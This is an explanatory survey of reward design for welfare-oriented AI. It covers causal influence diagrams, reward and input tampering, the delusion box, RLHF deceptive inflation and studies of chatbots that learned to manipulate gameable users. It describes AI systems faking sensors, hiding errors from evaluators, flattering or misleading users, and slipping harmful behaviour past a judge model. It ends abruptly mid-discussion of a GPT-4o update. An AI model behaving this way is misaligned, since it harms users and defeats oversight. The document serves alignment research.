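# Rewarding AI on Observed Signals or on Hidden Human Welfare

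## Rewards, hidden states and causal influence diagrams

Many AI systems learn by maximising a reward, a number that represents success at their task. When the task is to make a person better off, the designers have to decide what to base the reward on. They can use *observed signals*, which are what a sensor or a form records about the person, such as a facial expression, a rating or a spoken report. Or they can try to tie the reward to how the person is really doing, which is a *latent state*, a variable that nobody can read directly and that has to be inferred. The choice matters because it may be easier for a capable system to change the record, or the person, than to help the person.

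The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the best-known illustrations of both options in *Superintelligence*. Suppose programmers give a very capable machine the goal "make us smile", expecting it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. When the programmers forbid direct interference with those muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers then change the goal to "make us happy", and the machine implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Replacing an observed signal, smiling, with a latent state, happiness, removes the incentive to fake smiles, but the machine still achieves its goal by tampering with people's brains.

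In a commentary on the book, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains why the programmers fail to see this coming. People consider only a narrow range of ways to reach a goal because the rest never occur to them, and a machine without the same habits may search much more widely. The commentary also quotes Bostrom's answer to the objection that an intelligent machine would know what its makers meant. He replies that it may well know, but its goal is still the one they wrote down, so it would use that knowledge only to pursue that goal, for instance by stopping them from switching it off too early.

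Bostrom calls these cases "perverse instantiation" and defines them by the violation of the programmers' intentions. Wolf-Brenner argues in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* that this definition is too vague to use. If a man asks for a sandwich without mentioning that he is a vegetarian, a cook who brings him ham has violated nothing. People also use AI to find solutions they had not thought of. The makers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, arguably did not intend its 37th move in the second game, and they had no reason to regret it. This objection to the definition seems right, but it weakens the underlying worry less, because we can ask without mentioning intentions whether the machine, given what its reward depends on, gains by acting on the face or on the brain. Treating that question formally requires a few definitions.

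### Agents, states and four kinds of reward

An *agent* is a system that chooses *actions* to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. At each time step the world is in some *state*, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A *reward function* assigns each state a number, which is the reward. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists the model's assumptions: time is divided into separate steps, the agent is free to select its actions, and the laws of change stay the same over time. How much of the world the state has to include depends on the task. The positions of dirt and furniture may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, while an agent acting in the world at large may need a state that covers the entire universe.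 An assistant that looks after a person falls in between. Its state has to include her condition and, if the assistant can talk to her, her expectations.

The textbook model also assumes that the designer can choose rewards such that maximising them gets the task done. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors question that assumption, so they distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the agent receives.

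Usually neither the agent nor its reward function has access to the full state, which researchers call partial observation. Each gets an *observation*, such as a camera image. The image depends on the state and on the condition of the camera, including where the lens points, whether it is clean, and whether somebody has taped a picture over it. Everitt and colleagues write this as O = O(S; Θ), where S is the state and Θ is whatever determines how the observation depends on the state at that moment. In one of their toy worlds, the agent can change Θ to add fake diamonds to its own view.

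An agent that plans under partial observation needs some memory of what it has seen and done. A *belief state* summarises that history, keeping everything relevant to predicting what comes next. It can be an explicit probability distribution over hidden states, say 90 per cent that a patient is in pain and 10 per cent that she is not. It can also be the internal state of a neural network, which may hold the same information in a form much harder for people to read.

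With these pieces in place, designers have four things on which they might base a reward for human welfare.

An *observation-based reward* is a function of observed signals, R(O). Bostrom's smile goal is one example. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives another, in which a machine that collects reward when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips.

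A *true-state reward* is a function of the latent state itself, R(S). It is useful in analysis but impossible to implement. Petersen quotes Bostrom's explanation that programming languages do not contain "happiness" as a primitive term. Any definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers, and no one knows how to define happiness in those terms. Bostrom adds that a programmer who cared about justice, freedom or ecological balance would face similar difficulties.

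A *belief-based reward* is a function of the agent's own current beliefs about the latent state, R(B). Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard. An *estimate-based reward* comes from a separate model, which infers the latent state from data and passes its estimate to the agent as a score. The two are easy to confuse because both replace the raw signal with an inference, but they can produce different rewards. Under a belief-based reward, an agent that thinks a patient is miserable receives little reward, provided the reward function reads its beliefs correctly. Under an estimate-based reward, the agent may know that she is miserable and still receive a high reward because the separate model scores her as content.

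### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a picture of a decision problem that shows which variables an agent might have a reason to influence. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they helped people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict the behaviour of machines trained to optimise an objective.

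A causal influence diagram is a graph of nodes and arrows with no cycles. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent the agent's reward, and round chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, meaning that an outside intervention on the node at the arrow's tail can change the node at its head, but not the reverse. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, usually dotted, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can depend only on the nodes these links come from.

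*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with a hidden state. A system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, physical activity has one arrow to step count and another to fitness, which is the utility node. The recommendation also has an arrow to fitness. A dotted link runs from step count to the recommendation, but physical activity has no such link because it is hidden. The step count serves only as evidence of activity. If the designers instead rewarded the system for a high count, and its advice could affect how often the user shook the tracker, the system would have an incentive to raise the count.

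The arrows show only structure, so many different models fit one diagram. A model also specifies numerically how the value of each chance or utility node depends on the nodes that point to it. An analyst can use the diagram to draw conclusions about a system before anyone has measured those dependencies. These conclusions depend heavily on which arrows are missing, because each missing arrow represents an assumption that one thing has no direct effect on another.

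### The path test

Influence on a variable X can be a means to reward only if the agent can affect X and X affects the reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate this with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and who cares about the students' test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have a reason to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the lecturer can't influence it. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper neither depend on the decision nor affect the results. Under an earlier definition, in the calorie paper, an agent had an incentive on a variable if it would gain from being given control over it. By that standard a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no available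 move would bring it about.

A diagram combines the two requirements into one. Influencing X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node, meaning that the arrows lead from a decision through X to a reward.

Everitt and colleagues call the corresponding reason an *instrumental control incentive*. Let D be the decision and U the total reward. Write X(d) for the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d, and U[X(d)] for the reward that would have followed if X alone had taken that value, with the agent's actual choice otherwise left in place. An instrumental control incentive on X exists, given what the agent has observed, when for every optimal policy and some alternative d

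E(U[X(d)]) ≠ E(U).

In their example, a system recommends posts and collects reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. Suppose the user saw the posts the optimal policy would choose, but held the opinions she would have formed after reading apolitical posts. If this would change the expected number of clicks, the system earns its reward partly through its effect on her opinions.

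The path test follows from the definition. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X(d) equals X for every d. If no directed path leads from X to U, changing the value of X does not change U. In either case the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive on X, whatever numbers are used with the diagram. The longer version of *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves the other direction by constructing a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path stays at 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1. If X is instead given the value it would have had under 0, the reward drops from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on X.

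That proof shows only that at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive. If there is no path, the incentive is absent from every such model, but if there is a path, a particular system may still lack the incentive. This is because an arrow allows one variable to depend on another but doesn't require it to. For instance, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, an agent gains nothing by tampering with it, even if the diagram has paths through it. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams only to claim that an incentive is absent.

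An instrumental control incentive concerns only influence that serves as a means. If a policy changes a person drastically as a side effect, and nothing in the reward depends on the change, the test will show no such incentive on her. The method also doesn't compare incentives by strength, and it requires the analyst to know which variables cause which. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both limits, though they note that many of the arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective. The theorem covers a single decision, which is enough to represent the choice of a whole policy. The work on reward tampering applies the same reading to sequences of decisions.

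One further rule applies when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. If every directed path from X to a reward passes through at least one of the agent's own later actions, then X can affect the reward only by affecting what the agent does later. The agent gains nothing by misleading itself, so its only motive for influencing X is to make X more informative about something else, as when a doctor orders a clearer scan. This motive is often welcome but not always harmless. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what she wants.

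### Ann and her assistant

This example and its numbers are invented. Ann lives with an assistant that can talk to her, arrange treatment and watch her through a camera. She is in distress from a cause that treatment would remove. The assistant can take one of five actions. The camera reading, Ann's contentment and the value of her situation are each scored from 0 to 10, and a penalty for the action, in the same units, is subtracted from the assistant's reward.

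| Action | Cost | Camera reading | Present contentment | Value by Ann's original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Treat the cause of her distress | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Teach her that complaints are unwelcome, so that she hides distress | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Feed the camera a false picture | 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Talk her into expecting little | 1 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

*Standards* are the preferences, beliefs and expectations by which a person judges how things are going. The last column uses the standards Ann held before the assistant acted. When the assistant does nothing or treats her, the three measures agree. When it teaches her that complaints are unwelcome, she acts cheerful for the camera but is slightly worse off than before, because she now bears the distress alone. The false picture leaves Ann unchanged. It is an instance of *input tampering*, in which the assistant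 changes the information that reaches the reward function so that the reward no longer tracks the task.

If the agent talks her into expecting little, the camera's reading is still correct, because she really is content, at 9. But she is content because she now expects less, and her situation has got worse by the standards she had before those conversations. People disagree about whether this counts as *manipulation*, the objectionable part of an agent's influence on a person, and people's standards do change for good reasons too.

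In the diagram, the assistant's action is a decision node with four arrows leaving it:

- to Ann's circumstances, meaning what is wrong with her and what help and company she has;
- to her present standards;
- to her openness, meaning how readily she shows distress;
- to the camera feed, meaning whether the picture is genuine.

Arrows run from Ann's circumstances and present standards to her contentment, from her contentment and openness to her face, and from her face and the camera feed to the camera reading. Her original standards are a chance node with no arrow from the assistant, because they were fixed before it acted. They point to her present standards and, together with her circumstances, to the value in the last column. A dotted link runs from the camera reading to the assistant's second action, which affects Ann's later circumstances and so her later contentment.

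The reward designs differ in which node is the parent of the utility node. For an observation-based reward, the parent is the camera reading, and each of the four arrows out of the first action starts a directed path to that reading. For a belief-based reward, it is the assistant's belief about Ann, which depends on the reading and the assistant's memory of its own actions. For an estimate-based reward, it is the output of a separate model, which depends on the reading and any other records the designers supply.

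Now suppose, as an idealisation, that the utility node depends directly on Ann's contentment, both now and later. The camera feed still affects the reading, but the reading affects the reward only through the assistant's second action. The rule about later actions then implies that the assistant's only motive for influencing the feed is to see Ann better. It might clean the lens, but it would have no reason to fake the picture, because that would leave it with less information about her. Likewise, its only motive for influencing her openness is to have her show more of what she feels.

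This reasoning depends on the arrows that the diagram leaves out. If a nurse also watches the camera reading and comes when it is low, the reading directly affects Ann's circumstances. The assistant may then have a reason to fake a low reading that has nothing to do with information, which is to bring the nurse. The idealisation also leaves open whether "how Ann is doing" means her present contentment or the value of her situation by her original standards. The diagram has a path from the action through her present standards to her contentment, but no such path to the value in the last column.

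## Why rewards on observed signals invite interference

An observation-based reward depends both on the state of the world and on how a sensor records it. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by improving the world. If the agent can also alter the sensor, it can raise the reward that way instead, often with less effort.

### From the sensor to the reward

Everitt and colleagues model the problem with four variables at each time step: the state S, the condition of the sensor Θ, the observation O(S; Θ), and a reward that a fixed function computes from the observation alone. The agent's first action can change the next state and also the next condition of the sensor, so two directed paths lead from that action to the next reward:

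A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

An agent is doing its task when it earns reward through S₂ and tampering with the input when it earns reward through Θ₂. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent rewarded on observations may have an incentive to tamper with its reward function's input, though the path through Θ₂ does not by itself guarantee that incentive.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. At each time step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the input-tampering version, the reward function counts what appears in the camera image, and the agent can tape fake diamonds over the camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts ten steps and the grid holds one real diamond. If the agent takes six steps to push it to the goal area, it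 earns 1 on each of the remaining four, or 4 in total. If the agent instead takes two steps to reach the camera and tapes two fake diamonds over its view of the goal area, it earns 2 on each of the remaining eight, or 16 in total, even though the goal area is empty.

The reward function here counts correctly, and a more careful formula for counting diamonds would give the same 16. The designers could try to protect the camera instead, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look for changes to the objective that remove the motive to interfere. One such proposal is the belief-based reward, which Hibbard defends in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*.

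### The delusion box

The device in Hibbard's title is the "delusion box" from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which considers what an agent would do with complete control over its own input. The box sits between the agent and the rest of the world and applies a function to every observation before the agent receives it. At first the function leaves observations unchanged. But each of the agent's actions includes a new program for the box, so the agent can turn any observation into any other.

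The agents in the paper are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, modelled on a theoretical agent called AIXI. One of them is an ordinary reinforcement learner, whose observations contain a reward between 0 and 1. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau also estimate how sure it must be that the box exists before it does this. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it would get by behaving normally in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Behaving normally is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that normal behaviour earns the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore turns to the box at the latest when

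P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is two thirds if normal behaviour earns 0.5 on average, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. An agent that already does well must be more confident about the box before it abandons normal behaviour, but a sufficiently confident agent will do so whenever normal behaviour earns less than the maximum.

Ring and Orseau's other agents suggest that the problem extends beyond forging a reward number. A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, only a goal defined in terms of its observations, and it programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains by guessing its next input correctly, makes the box produce something trivially easy to guess. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it gains by ruling out hypotheses about the world, and signals it makes itself rule out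 very little. Ring and Orseau conclude that this last design may suit general AI best. It is not much help for making somebody better off, since an agent that gains only by learning about a person gains nothing from her recovery. They present their results as informal statements supported by arguments, with proofs where they could find them.

An agent might hold back from interfering if it sees through the same camera that feeds its reward function, because taping a picture over the lens would blind it. In the diagram, a dotted information link runs from O₂ to the agent's next action, and a faked O₂ gives the agent no information about the world. That matters to the agent as long as its later actions still affect its reward. The tape might peel, or somebody might be on the way to remove it, and an agent that can see is better able to prevent this. The agent therefore has some reason to keep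 the sensor accurate. This reason is weak, though, because it disappears if the false picture is perfect and permanent, since later actions then make no difference to the reward.

An agent with its own sensors lacks even this restraint, because it can fake the reward function's camera without losing any information. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner is in this position because it can overwrite the reward number and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the whole observation, so they can cheat only by losing their information about the environment.

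In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite an agent's code, which would stop it from using the delusion box. The two agents then behave differently. The reinforcement learner forges its reward while still watching for threats, and Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal-seeking agent can't watch the world for threats while the box replaces what it observes, so it may first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

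### Tampering and gaming

Agents can also collect undeserved reward without touching a sensor. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns that turning in circles earns the most reward. Everitt and colleagues call this reward *gaming*. The robot's sensors work and its reward function is unaltered, but the designers wrote a poor function, and the remedy is to write a better one. *Tampering* means changing the process that computes the reward, which an agent can do at three points.

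An agent can interfere with its reward by changing the input, as with the fake diamonds, or by changing the reward function itself. In another version of the grid, two tiles hold the reward for each diamond, initially +1, and for each rock, initially −1. Stepping on a tile flips the sign of the reward it holds. The agent gets the most reward by flipping the value of rocks and filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. It still sees the grid accurately, but its reward function now assigns a different value to rocks.

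The agent can also tamper with human feedback if the designers use that feedback to train the reward function while the agent is at work. In the grid for this case, the agent doesn't know the user's tastes at the start. She is equally likely to want or not want rocks, and the same is true of diamonds. The agent can visit an expert, who reports her tastes correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach. After asking the expert, the agent collects only what the user wants, which is one object on average. After asking the fool, it collects both and gets a reward of 2, although the two objects together are worth 0 to the user on average. The agent therefore has a reason to seek out the fool if the reward model treats all feedback as correct. Everitt and colleagues add cases in which the agent influences the user herself to answer as the fool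 would. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect might tell her that people who ask for rocks enjoy great luxury in the afterlife, and then ask what she would like.

Whether an act counts as input tampering or feedback tampering depends on how the designers use the person's response. Suppose Ann's assistant flatters her into giving it five stars. If a fixed formula turns the stars into reward, the assistant has tampered with the input. If the stars are training data for a reward model, it has tampered with the feedback, and the damage may spread to situations Ann never rated. The two cases feel the same to Ann, but they need different fixes, because a design that stops the assistant from gaining by changing its reward function may do nothing to protect the input.

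### A person in the channel

The grid has nobody standing between the diamonds and the camera. When the hidden state is a person's welfare, the signal usually passes through the person before it reaches any device:

action → welfare → expression → sensor → reward

The assistant can raise the reward honestly, by improving Ann's welfare and letting the improvement show. It can also interfere with the sensor, by feeding the camera a false picture, or with Ann's expression of her welfare, by teaching her that complaints are unwelcome. In the formula O(S; Θ), the camera feed and Ann's openness both belong to Θ, because both determine how her condition turns into a reading.

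A false picture doesn't change Ann, and an engineer who compares it with the room will find it. But to change her expression, the assistant has to act on Ann herself. The change stays with her, even when she is with people who have nothing to do with the assistant, and comparing the picture with her face won't expose the interference because the picture is genuine.

Her case can now be calculated. Under an observation-based reward, the assistant receives the camera reading minus the cost of the action:

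| Action | Reading minus cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the camera a false picture | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Teach her to hide distress | 9 − 1 | 8 |
| Talk her into expecting little | 9 − 1 | 8 |
| Treat the cause of her distress | 8 − 3 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 3 − 0 | 3 |

The assistant fakes the picture, and it would do so even if treatment carried no deduction from its reward. Treatment would then earn 8, which is less than the false picture earns and no more than hiding Ann's distress or lowering her expectations earns. Treatment can bring Ann only to 8 because that is as well as she can actually be, while a faked reading has no such limit. For treatment to earn the most at its present deduction, the deduction would have to be more than 5 for the false picture and more than 4 each for hiding her distress and lowering her expectations.

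If the engineers make the camera impossible to fool, the 9 disappears from the table, and the best remaining options are the two 8s. Both mean changing Ann, so the interference moves from the camera to her. The reward gives the assistant no reason to prefer either one, although in one Ann is miserable but looks cheerful, and in the other she is content with a worse life.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that ratings and approval raise the same difficulty. A person has to observe what a system does before she can judge it, so a directed path always runs from the system's behaviour through the person to her feedback. The system can then get better feedback by influencing her mood or preferences. Long interactions strengthen the effect, but the incentive exists even when the system acts only once, since a post that stirs up its reader may get an immediate "like".

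An obvious response is to help the person giving feedback. Under *scalable oversight*, a second AI system advises her, perhaps by pointing out that a plausible summary has left out the main point. Ward and colleagues think this may make her harder to fool, but the path through her preferences remains, and the learning system gains a reason to deceive the adviser as well. They reach a similar conclusion about tools that let the person see inside the system and reward it for what she finds. The system may then have an incentive to obscure its internal workings, at least if training shapes those workings in response to the feedback. Both methods lengthen or duplicate the feedback channel, but a diagram can't show how much harder this makes interference.

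### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

An agent can exploit differences between what is recorded and what happened without altering a sensor or a person, as long as several different outcomes look the same to whoever judges them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train most chatbots. In its simple form, a person compares pairs of attempts at a task, a reward model learns to predict her choices, and the system is trained to maximise the predicted reward. Earlier theory assumed that she sees everything that happened, but Lang and colleagues assume that she sees only observations, forms beliefs about what happened, and tends to choose the attempt with the higher expected value given those beliefs.

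G is the true value of an attempt, and G_obs is the value the evaluator expects after seeing the attempt's observations. J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over the attempts a policy produces. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons standard RLHF selects a policy that maximises J_obs, so it favours policies whose attempts look good to the evaluator.

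Her errors come in two directions. The overestimation error of an attempt is G_obs − G when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher J_obs. It looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
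- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower J. The evaluator underrates it less, but the policy gives up real value to achieve this.

Overjustification can be a problem even though it involves informing somebody. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

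Their theorem compares a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select with a policy that RLHF would select but that is not truly optimal. If observations are deterministic, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the optimal one. This follows because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

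One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. After installing drivers for a graphics card, it can stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. It can run the CUDA installation normally or with a setting that suppresses error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows only that the drivers were installed, she cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely.

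| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, then stopped | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, logging openly is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth only (11 − 5)/2 = 3 but looks to the evaluator like (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, where −2 is the average of 1 and −5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation. With these values, hiding errors earns more reward than logging them whenever the evaluator, on seeing such a log, puts the probability of a concealed failure below five sixths.

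Making evaluators more suspicious can distort the assistant's behaviour in another way. Suppose that the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and that the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator scores it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. An open attempt is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, and the evaluator's average score is the same. Suppressing errors now scores slightly lower, at about −2.9. The assistant therefore makes the open attempt, taking on a job that will probably fail in order to show that it has nothing to hide, which is called overjustification.

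The evaluator misjudges these logs because she does not know the assistant's policy. If she had known that it always tries to install CUDA with errors suppressed, she would have known that the short log meant the installation had failed, and she would have valued it correctly. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J if the evaluator were an ideal reasoner who knew both the policy and how the environment works, though they call this case unrealistic.

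They also find that the learning algorithm can sometimes correct for the evaluator's blind spots if it has an accurate model of what she believes on seeing each log. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a version that accounted for her limited view found it three times. In the remaining test, the first installation case above, the corrected version still suppressed errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without error suppression, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward model can assign an enormous value to success with errors suppressed, offset it with a low value for success without suppression, and still predict all her choices. The feedback also left the right answer undetermined in one of the three successful tests, and Lang and colleagues attribute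 that success to luck.

The theorem assumes an idealised evaluator who calculates expected values and forms beliefs about entire sequences of events. Lang and colleagues consider this model of her choices optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Experiments on language models have found similar behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator's preferences don't change, that she has no moods, and that the system cannot tell her directly how its work turned out. If Ann were the evaluator, the theorem could cover an assistant that shows her a misleading log, but not one that talks her into expecting less, because that changes the standards by which she compares outcomes.

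## What systems trained on people's reactions have done

A causal influence diagram can show that an agent might gain by influencing the person who rates it, but not whether a trained system will learn how. Training strengthens only behaviour the system tries, and developers usually start from a model they have already taught to behave well. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have trained chatbots on simulated reactions and compared real people's approval with other measures of how those people fared.

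### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from their own users. Developers mostly rely on paid annotators instead, but companies have an incentive to train on users' ratings because the ratings are free and satisfied users tend to come back.

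The users in these experiments were language models prompted to play a person and rate the chatbot's replies. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for them. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, to make replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta that at first behaved well in almost all situations.

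The experiments covered four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
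| Advice on a risky step | Taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

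The experiments used simulated users designed to give harmful replies better ratings, so the results can't establish how often real users create such an incentive. They do show that, where the incentive exists, a simple training method can find it from random variation in the replies of an initially well-behaved model.

The settings also differ in how much the chatbot has to change the user to earn its reward. In the political conversations, it earns approval by appealing to opinions she already holds. In the booking conversations, it earns approval by making her falsely believe that she has a ticket. In the advice conversations, it influences what she does next, and her experience of doing it affects her later ratings. If she acted as she would have after honest advice, whatever the chatbot said, its expected reward would be lower. This meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive,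 so the advice setting comes closest to the case the theory describes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, because they made the harmful step turn out pleasantly.

### When only a few users can be won over

Most people who ask a chatbot about a drug problem probably don't reward it for telling them to take more, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Some, whom they call "gameable", rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others seemed independent and rated harmful encouragement poorly.

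Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. It also didn't depend on users being described as gullible, since the chatbot could learn to tell the two groups apart by other differences.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose that 70 per cent of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10 per cent approve of harmful encouragement, while for gameable users the figures are 30 and 90 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, the chatbot can expect the following approval rates:

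| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Honest advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for gameable users only | 70.4% |

The ordinary users' good judgement makes the chatbot honest with them but doesn't help the other users, because the chatbot can treat the two groups differently. A developer who watched only the overall approval rate would see it rise by about one percentage point.

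Paid annotators offer some protection here. The chatbot usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they rate.

### What the safeguards achieved

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data.

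They also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one with a written list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations the judge let through.

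In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users who are falsely told they have a ticket will eventually find out, but they may never learn that the booking tool was broken if they are persuaded to stay home. The tamper-proof camera in Ann's case likewise blocked one route to reward and left a less visible one open.

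Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Adding safety examples improved the therapy chatbot's scores on these tests but did not make it much less harmful to the users it had learned to target.

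The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. It usually justified the harmful reply as being good for the user, and sometimes proposed to deceive her for her own benefit. Williams and colleagues are cautious about treating this as evidence of an intention to manipulate, because the reasoning that a language model writes down may not be what produces its answer. An incentive analysis doesn't depend on whether the chatbot had such an intention. It identifies which behaviour earns more reward, and a chatbot can learn that behaviour without representing the user's approval as a goal.

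Some researchers expect manipulation to get worse when training rewards the results of longer conversations. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was unstable. Their result may therefore reflect a weak training method, and it is little evidence that the incentive to manipulate is weak.

The study's main limitation is that it had no ratings from real people. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real users would be expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. They cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found with human participants that training on feedback can teach models to mislead people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Their finding makes the general mechanism more credible, but it doesn't show how many real users would reward a chatbot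 for encouraging them to harm themselves.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

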